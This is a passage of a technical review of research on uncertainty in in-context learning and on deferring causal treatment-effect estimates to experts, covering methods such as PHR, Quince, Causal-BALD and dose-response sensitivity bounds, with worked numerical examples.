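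The NLL version is also sensitive to having too few examples. With a short prompt, a continuation can follow the wrong mechanism, which makes the real held-out examples look improbable. In tests on polynomial curves, low p-values were associated with large prediction errors under the NLL but not under the NLML. Jesson and colleagues recommend the NLL where mistakes have serious consequences, and the NLML where it matters more to save computing time or hand fewer cases to a person.

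They tested whether the p-value could separate tasks within a model's ability from tasks outside it:

- **Language:** Llama-2-7B can do SST2 and AG News but is close to guessing on RTE and Medical QP. The NLL version told the two pairs apart better than chance at every threshold from 0.01 to 0.5. The NLML version was less reliable with few examples and a low threshold.
- **Tables of numbers:** A network trained on one family of random curves faced curves from a different family. Both versions did better than chance at every threshold.
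- **Images:** A network trained on tiny pictures of house numbers had to complete half-finished images, some of them handwritten digits or photographs of objects. Both versions were more than two-thirds accurate at every threshold. That is a modest standard, since two of the three image sets were outside the network's training, and a rule that rejected everything would be right about two-thirds of the time if the sets were equally represented.

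The language tests used 20 rounds, so the p-value could only be a multiple of 0.05. With a threshold of either 0.01 or 0.05, the test therefore rejects a task only when all 20 generated sets look more probable than the real one.

For classification, a user with labelled held-out examples could count the model's errors instead of computing a p-value. The p-value is more useful when there is no single right answer, as in completing an image. The score also covers every token in an example, including the query. Because a film review has many tokens and its label has only one, the p-value may partly reflect how familiar the model is with that kind of text. Four text datasets are too few to rule this out.

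### The dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian

Both methods depend on examples that the model invents, a step that Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) question in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* A Bayesian model gains no information from examples it invents, so on average they should not change its predictions. In the clinic example, the fourth patient had a 68% chance of disease. If a model invented results for the fourth and fifth patients many times, its average prediction for the sixth should still be 68%. This is called the martingale property, and a model that violates it is not Bayesian.

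Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama-2-7B to GPT-4, on simple synthetic data. When given 50 results resembling coin flips, most models generated the next 25 as a Bayesian model would, though GPT-4 often did not. More models deviated from Bayesian behavior when they generated 100 results. On numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model they tried except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on short invented patient records. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian, but note that their data are much simpler than ordinary language tasks.

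A continuation that drifts is no longer a fair draw from the mechanisms that fit the prompt. Jesson and colleagues reply that the tests are strict, and that even though real models do not pass them, the Bayesian view is useful. As evidence, they cite the PHR's record in predicting errors.

One of the paper's own results fits the objection. On SST2, lengthening the continuations beyond five examples made the estimate worse, as one would expect if drift builds up, although according to Doob's theorem it should have improved. The PHR's success on the easier tasks is therefore a reason to use it on similar tasks, but only weak evidence that the models are Bayesian.

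Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, found the opposite pattern on multiple-choice questions. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in sequence, with its earlier answers in its context. Its probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting with five independently sampled answers removed most of the shift. Falck and colleagues started their models with 50 real observations, which may explain why their results differ. Kim and colleagues caution that stable average probabilities are necessary for the martingale property but do not prove it.

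The order of the examples affects a language model's answers, which rules out exact Bayesian prediction. But Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* that a model's predictions can still be close to Bayesian. After 256 zeros and ones, the predictions of Qwen2.5-7B were only 0.02 bits per symbol worse than a Bayesian model's. (Chlon and colleagues first mixed a small uniform probability into the model's predictions to avoid extreme values.) They scored single predictions after given data, so their result does not show that long continuations that a model generates are reliable.

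Jayasekera, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning*, avoid long continuations by adding a few extra queries to the prompt and letting the model answer them. They search for the queries that leave the model's final prediction least uncertain. If the model is approximately Bayesian, the remaining uncertainty is an upper limit on the aleatoric part, which gives a lower limit on the epistemic part. To bring the model closer to Bayesian behavior, they average its predictions over shuffled examples and reject extra queries that shift its average prediction too far.

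Training can also make a model more Bayesian. *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of Gemma-2 9B on a flight-recommendation task with an ideal Bayesian assistant, which infers a traveller's preferences from past choices. The original model agreed with the assistant at about the chance rate of one in three. A version trained on travellers' true choices agreed 69% of the time, and one trained on the assistant's recommendations agreed 84% of the time. Whether the Bayesian assumption is reasonable therefore depends on the model's training and on the task.

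### Newer models and free-form answers

No published study appears to apply the PHR or the generative predictive p-value to the leading models of 2026. The largest model in either paper is from the Llama-2 or Gemma-2 family.

The PHR also remains untested on free-form answers, because every answer in the text experiments was a single token. Longer answers can be worded in many ways, and an unusual but correct wording could have such a low probability that the PHR would count it as a hallucination. Jesson and colleagues give the example of the integral of x² from −3 to 3, which is 18 but could also be correctly written as "eighteen", "XVIII" or "9+9".

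*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a paper from Gal's group, deals with varied wording by measuring how much sampled answers differ in meaning. This requires a second model to compare the meanings. The method is meant to detect "confabulations", answers that are wrong and arbitrary, such as a drug target that changes each time someone asks. Like the PHR, it is not designed to catch a mistake the model makes consistently.

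## How to decide when a treatment-effect estimate should be left to an expert

Jesson's doctoral work dealt with deferring treatment recommendations, which depend on an estimate of how a treatment would affect a particular patient.

An individual treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome with the treatment and the same person's outcome without it. One of the two is always missing, so researchers estimate the average difference among people who share the same recorded characteristics $x$, such as age and test results. This is the conditional average treatment effect:

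$$\tau(x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y^1 - Y^0 \mid X = x\,],$$

where $Y^1$ is the outcome with the treatment and $Y^0$ the outcome without it.

### What records of past treatment can show

A randomised trial assigns treatment by chance, so the treated and untreated groups are comparable. Trials are often too expensive or unethical, so researchers use records of ordinary care, in which doctors and patients chose the treatments. Comparing treated and untreated people with the same $x$ correctly estimates the treatment's effect only under certain conditions, two of which often fail.

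One condition for estimating a treatment effect is overlap, which means that every kind of person has some chance of receiving each treatment. If doctors never gave a drug to people over 80, the records contain no evidence of how it affects them.

The other is the absence of hidden confounding, meaning that no unrecorded factor affects both who receives a treatment and how patients fare. *B-Learner* (Oprescu, Dorn and colleagues, 2023), which Jesson co-authored, gives the example of social support. Patients with more support may be more likely both to receive a treatment and to recover without it. If the records omit social support, the treatment will then look better than it is, and adding more records of the same kind will not correct the error.

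### Too few similar patients

In *Identifying Causal-Effect Inference Failure with Uncertainty-Aware Models* (2020), Jesson, Shalit and colleagues assume there is no hidden confounding and look for patients the model has too little information about. Jesson and Sören Mindermann contributed equally to the paper.

The usual way to handle poor overlap is to estimate each person's chance of treatment, called the propensity score, and discard anyone whose score is close to 0 or 1. Jesson and colleagues instead defer the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty. They train neural networks to predict the outcome with treatment, $\mu_1$, and without it, $\mu_0$. They then use Monte Carlo dropout to draw many versions $\omega$ of the networks and measure how much the predicted effects vary:

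$$\mathrm{Var}_{\omega}\big[\mu_1(x;\omega) - \mu_0(x;\omega)\big].$$

If few people like the patient received the treatment, the versions' predictions of the outcome with treatment differ, so the variance is high. The variance is also high if the data contain few people like the patient, treated or untreated. A propensity score does not measure this scarcity.

To show how propensity scores can mislead, the researchers built a dataset in which images of handwritten digits stand in for patients. Half of the images are nines, and one in nine of these receives the treatment. Twos always receive it, and the other digits receive it half the time. Because nines are so common, there are twice as many treated nines as treated fours, for example, so the effect on nines should be the easiest to estimate. But standard rules for discarding examples with low propensity scores would start removing nines,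 which can be worse than discarding images at random. Deferring to an expert based on epistemic uncertainty led to significantly fewer wrong recommendations.

They also used two standard benchmarks with simulated outcomes, because scoring the estimates requires knowing the true effects. IHDP is based on the Infant Health and Development Program, and ACIC 2016 comes from a data-analysis competition. In one version of IHDP, they left children of unmarried mothers, about half of the total, out of the training data but kept them in the test data. The table gives the typical error (root mean square) in the estimated effects after deferral, for a model with separate networks for treated and untreated people.

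| Benchmark | Share deferred | Deferred at random | Deferred by propensity score | Deferred by epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 10% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| IHDP, unmarried mothers missing from training | 50% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| ACIC 2016 | 10% | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Using epistemic uncertainty to decide which estimates to leave to an expert gave the lowest error for all six types of model tested. The advantage was largest when part of the population was missing from the training data. In that case, using the propensity score did no better than choosing at random for one of the models.

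When Jesson and colleagues count wrong recommendations, they add no penalty for deferred cases, as if experts were free and never made mistakes. They say the right threshold for deferral depends on the consequences of wrongly giving or withholding treatment, which differ from one field to another.

### An unrecorded cause

Many versions of a network can give nearly the same estimate and all be wrong in the same way because the records omit a confounder. *Quantifying Ignorance in Individual-Level Causal-Effect Estimates under Hidden Confounding* (Jesson, Mindermann and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with a method called Quince. It gives a range of possible effects, which widens as the user assumes stronger hidden confounding.

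The records show $e(x)$, the share of people with characteristics $x$ who received the treatment. With a hidden confounder, the true chance $e(x, y)$ also depends on the outcome $y$ that the person would have. The user chooses a number Γ (later papers write Λ), and Quince assumes that the true odds of treatment differ from the recorded odds by at most that factor:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \;\le\; \frac{e(x,y)}{1-e(x,y)} \Big/ \frac{e(x)}{1-e(x)} \;\le\; \Gamma.$$

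Suppose half of the patients of a certain kind received a drug, so the recorded odds of treatment are 1 to 1. With Γ = 2, the true odds lie between 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, so the true chance of treatment is between 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose also that 75% of the treated patients and 45% of the untreated patients recovered. With no hidden confounding, the drug would raise the chance of recovery by 30 percentage points.

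To allow for unequal chances of treatment, the method weights each treated patient by 1 divided by their true chance. A patient with a chance of 1/3 stands in for 3 patients, and one with a chance of 2/3 stands in for 1.5. The recovery rate under treatment is lowest if everyone who recovered has a weight of 1.5 and everyone else has a weight of 3. When the outcome is simply recovery or no recovery, and $m$ is the recorded recovery rate, the paper's formulas reduce to

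$$\text{lower} = m - \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha' + 1 - m}, \qquad \text{upper} = m + \frac{m(1-m)}{\alpha' + m},$$

where $\alpha'$ is the smallest weight divided by the gap between the largest and the smallest. Here it is 1.5 / (3 − 1.5) = 1. The lower bound for treated patients is therefore 0.75 − 0.1875/1.25 = 0.60, and the upper bound is 0.86. The same calculation for untreated patients gives 0.29 and 0.62. In the worst case for the drug, recovery is 60% with it and 62% without it. In the best case, it is 86% with the drug and 29% without. The effect could be anything from −2 to +57 points, and because that range includes zero, Quince defers the case.

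The full method repeats this with an ensemble of networks and widens the range by two standard deviations at each end, so that it also reflects poor overlap and unfamiliar patients. For each patient, the researchers find the smallest Γ at which the range reaches zero. Patients with the lowest values go to the expert first, because it would take the least confounding to change their recommendations.

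They tested the ranges on simulated data in which they had set the true Γ. Their policy was to treat only when the whole range favoured treatment, and they scored it by how much worse its average outcome was than the best possible policy's. With the correct Γ, this error (multiplied by 100) was between 0.07 and 0.13. An earlier method by Kallus and colleagues, on which Quince builds, had errors between 0.10 and 0.52.

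Choosing the wrong Γ mattered more than the choice of method. When the true value was about 4.5 and the model assumed 1.6, the error was 3.99. With the two values reversed, it was 0.38. Assuming too little confounding therefore produced about ten times the error of assuming too much, at least in a simulation where doubtful cases went untreated.

In a version with images of digits, policies that used the correct Γ had average costs of −1.38 to −1.40, close to the ideal of −1.41. The paper also lists −1.98 for a policy that assumed too little confounding, but this is presumably a misprint, since no policy can do better than the ideal. The researchers then hid one characteristic in IHDP from the model. Deferring by the full range left fewer wrong recommendations than deferring by either epistemic uncertainty or sensitivity to confounding alone.

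After publication, Angela Zhou and Tim Rudner pointed out inaccuracies in the paper's background section and in the proof of its main theorem, which Jesson and colleagues corrected. According to the theorem, the estimates converge to "tight bounds" as the data grows. Oprescu and colleagues later classed these bounds as valid but not sharp, meaning that the bounds contain the true effect if Γ is large enough but can also include effects that the data and the chosen Γ together rule out.

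In the worked example, exactly half of the patients received the drug, so the weights of the treated patients must average 2. The weights behind the 60% bound average 1.875, which would mean that 53% of patients had received it. The sharp formula excludes weights that contradict the actual share of treated patients.

| | Recorded | Quince, Γ = 2 | Sharp bounds, Γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 75% | 60% to 86% | 63% to 81% |
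| Recovery without it | 45% | 29% to 62% | 34% to 59% |
| Effect in percentage points | 30 | −2 to 57 | 4 to 48 |

Under the sharp bounds, the drug helps even in the worst case, so there is no reason to defer to an expert. Quince's bounds are safe, but they can lead to unnecessary deferrals.

### Choosing which outcomes to measure

A hospital may know who received a treatment but have to pay for a test, such as a biopsy, to find out how each patient fared. Choosing which cases to measure is a form of active learning, in which a model helps select its own training data. *Causal-BALD* (2021), by joint first authors Jesson and Panagiotis Tigas and their colleagues, adapts BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), which picks the cases where versions of a model disagree most.

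Choosing to biopsy the patients whose treatment effects are most uncertain wastes money when overlap between treated and untreated patients is poor. If everyone over 80 received the drug, its effect on them is very uncertain because nobody knows how they would have fared without it, and more biopsies of treated patients won't show that.

Jesson and colleagues compare several scoring rules, called acquisition functions. The simplest, μBALD, is the variance of the predicted outcome under the treatment $t$ that the patient actually received. Measuring that outcome can reduce this variance, but the rule ignores whether the model knows anything about the other treatment, $t'$. Another rule, ρBALD, divides the variance of the effect by the variance of the outcome under $t'$, which favours patients whose missing outcome the model can predict well. Their preferred rule, μρBALD, multiplies the two:

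$$\mathrm{Var}(\mu_t) \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\tau)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t'})}.$$

Ann and Bob are hypothetical treated patients whose outcomes under treatment both have a variance of 4. The records include many untreated people similar to Ann, and the variance of her outcome without treatment is 0.5. The records include no untreated people similar to Bob, and the variance of his outcome without treatment is 16. If the errors in the two predictions are independent, the variance of the effect is 4.5 for Ann and 20 for Bob, so choosing the most uncertain effect would select Bob. Under μρBALD, Ann scores 4 × 4.5/0.5 = 36 and Bob scores 4 × 20/16 = 5.

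The researchers tested the rules on a synthetic dataset, on IHDP and on digit images. They acquired about 300 outcomes from a pool of 10,000 in the synthetic data and 3,000 from a pool of 35,000 images. All the rules that target reducible uncertainty beat random selection, selection by propensity score and an earlier active-learning method. Much of the gain came from targeting reducible uncertainty alone, since μBALD, which does not correct for overlap, also beat these alternatives. μρBALD, which does correct for overlap, performed significantly better still on two of the three datasets.

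These savings don't count the separate validation set, with known outcomes, that Jesson and colleagues used to choose between versions of the model. For the digit images, this set contained 15,000 examples, five times as many as they acquired for training. They acknowledge that such a set may not be available in practice. They also warn that with hidden confounding, the method could select an unrepresentative sample and perform worse for some groups, and the model's uncertainty would not reveal it.

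Later researchers have criticised the scoring rules. *Enhancing Treatment Effect Estimation via Active Learning* (2025) objects that they depend heavily on accurate uncertainty estimates and on models that take a lot of computation to train. *Causal-EPIG* (2025) objects that BALD focuses on learning a model's internal parameters, some of which may have little to do with the treatment effect. It instead scores each possible measurement by how much information the result would give about the effects researchers want to predict.

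### When the treatment is a dose

Many treatments vary in amount, such as the dose of a drug or the price of a product. For these treatments, overlap almost certainly fails in any finite dataset, because no group of similar people will have received every possible amount. *Scalable Sensitivity and Uncertainty Analyses for Causal-Effect Estimates of Continuous-Valued Interventions* (Jesson, Solal and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis of hidden confounding to such treatments.

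A dose on a continuous scale has a probability density instead of a probability. Densities can exceed 1, so the odds in Quince's formula could turn negative. The researchers therefore limit the ratio of the densities themselves:

$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \;\le\; \frac{p(t \mid x)}{p(t \mid y_t, x)} \;\le\; \Lambda,$$

where $p(t \mid x)$ is the recorded density of dose $t$ and $p(t \mid y_t, x)$ is the true density for people who would have outcome $y_t$ at that dose. With Λ = 1, the result is a single dose-response curve, and with larger values it becomes a band. To allow for limited data, the researchers refit the model on resampled versions of the dataset and widen the band accordingly. In simulations with 100,000 examples, the bands contained the true curve wherever the true ratio was within the assumed limits.

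They then worked with climate scientists on how particles from human emissions, called aerosols, affect clouds. Aerosols can make clouds brighter and longer-lasting, which cools the Earth, but the size and even the direction of the effect depend on local conditions. The treatment was aerosol optical depth, a satellite measure of how much aerosol is in the air, and the outcome was the clouds' optical thickness. The data were daily averages over areas of one degree of latitude by one of longitude. The weather in neighbouring areas may also be a confounder, so the researchers used a Transformer to account for it.

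As Λ grew, the band became wide enough to fit two conflicting hypotheses, that aerosols thicken clouds considerably and that they have little effect. At log Λ = 0.2, which allows the densities to differ by about 22%, the top of the band agreed with aircraft measurements. The satellite data therefore cannot show which hypothesis is right if confounding of even this modest strength is plausible.

Jesson and colleagues describe the application as a test of the method on a simplified problem. Optical depth is an imperfect substitute for the amount and type of aerosol, the daily averages may mix different kinds of cloud, and even a more detailed model would miss some confounders. They say experts need to check the results further.

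Researchers have since proposed several alternatives. *Partial Identification of Dose Responses with Hidden Confounders* (2022), which Myrl Marmarelis led and Jesson co-authored, uses a different sensitivity model for doses. *Sharp Bounds for Generalized Causal Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) gives sharp bounds for yes-or-no treatments, doses, and treatments that change over time.

In *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding*, Zhang (2026) points out that the 2022 model and its successors work only for doses that similar people have some chance of receiving. Zhang's bounds also cover doses outside the observed range, but the user has to specify how quickly the outcome can change with the dose and how quickly the chance of receiving a dose can change.

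### Choosing a strength of confounding that data cannot reveal

The main objection to these methods is that they need a value for Γ or Λ, which observational data cannot supply. Zhang gives an example of two imaginary worlds that produce identical records, even though a dose of zero gives the best average outcome in one and the worst in the other. Someone who assumes too little confounding will get a narrow range that may exclude the true effect.

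In the dose paper, Jesson and colleagues accept that the data cannot identify the strength of confounding, but they argue that the parameter Λ lets an expert state what strength is plausible and see what follows from it. The usual alternative, a single estimate with no range, assumes there is no confounding. Because few experts think in density ratios, the researchers also convert Λ into the share of the unexplained range of outcomes that the expert attributes to hidden confounders. An expert can then ask for the band that corresponds to, say, half of that range.

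Oprescu and colleagues describe two ways to make the choice less arbitrary. Researchers can drop a recorded characteristic, such as age, see how much confounding this creates, and ask whether they are likely to have missed anything that important. They can also find the Γ at which a decision would change and judge whether confounding that strong is plausible. In the worked example, Quince's range reaches zero at a Γ of about 1.9, so a doctor only has to judge whether a hidden factor could nearly double or halve the odds of treatment.

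Quince's ranking of patients uses the same idea, so a hospital that can refer a fixed number of cases doesn't have to choose a Γ. But the ranking treats hidden confounding as equally likely for every patient. If doctors relied on unrecorded information mainly for the sickest patients, some of those patients could rank as safe even though their estimates were the most biased.

Evidence from outside the records can narrow the choice of Γ. In *Hidden yet quantifiable*, De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023) use a randomised trial alongside observational data to estimate a lower limit on the strength of confounding. This can show that a chosen Γ is too small, which was the worse mistake in Quince's simulations, but not that it is large enough.
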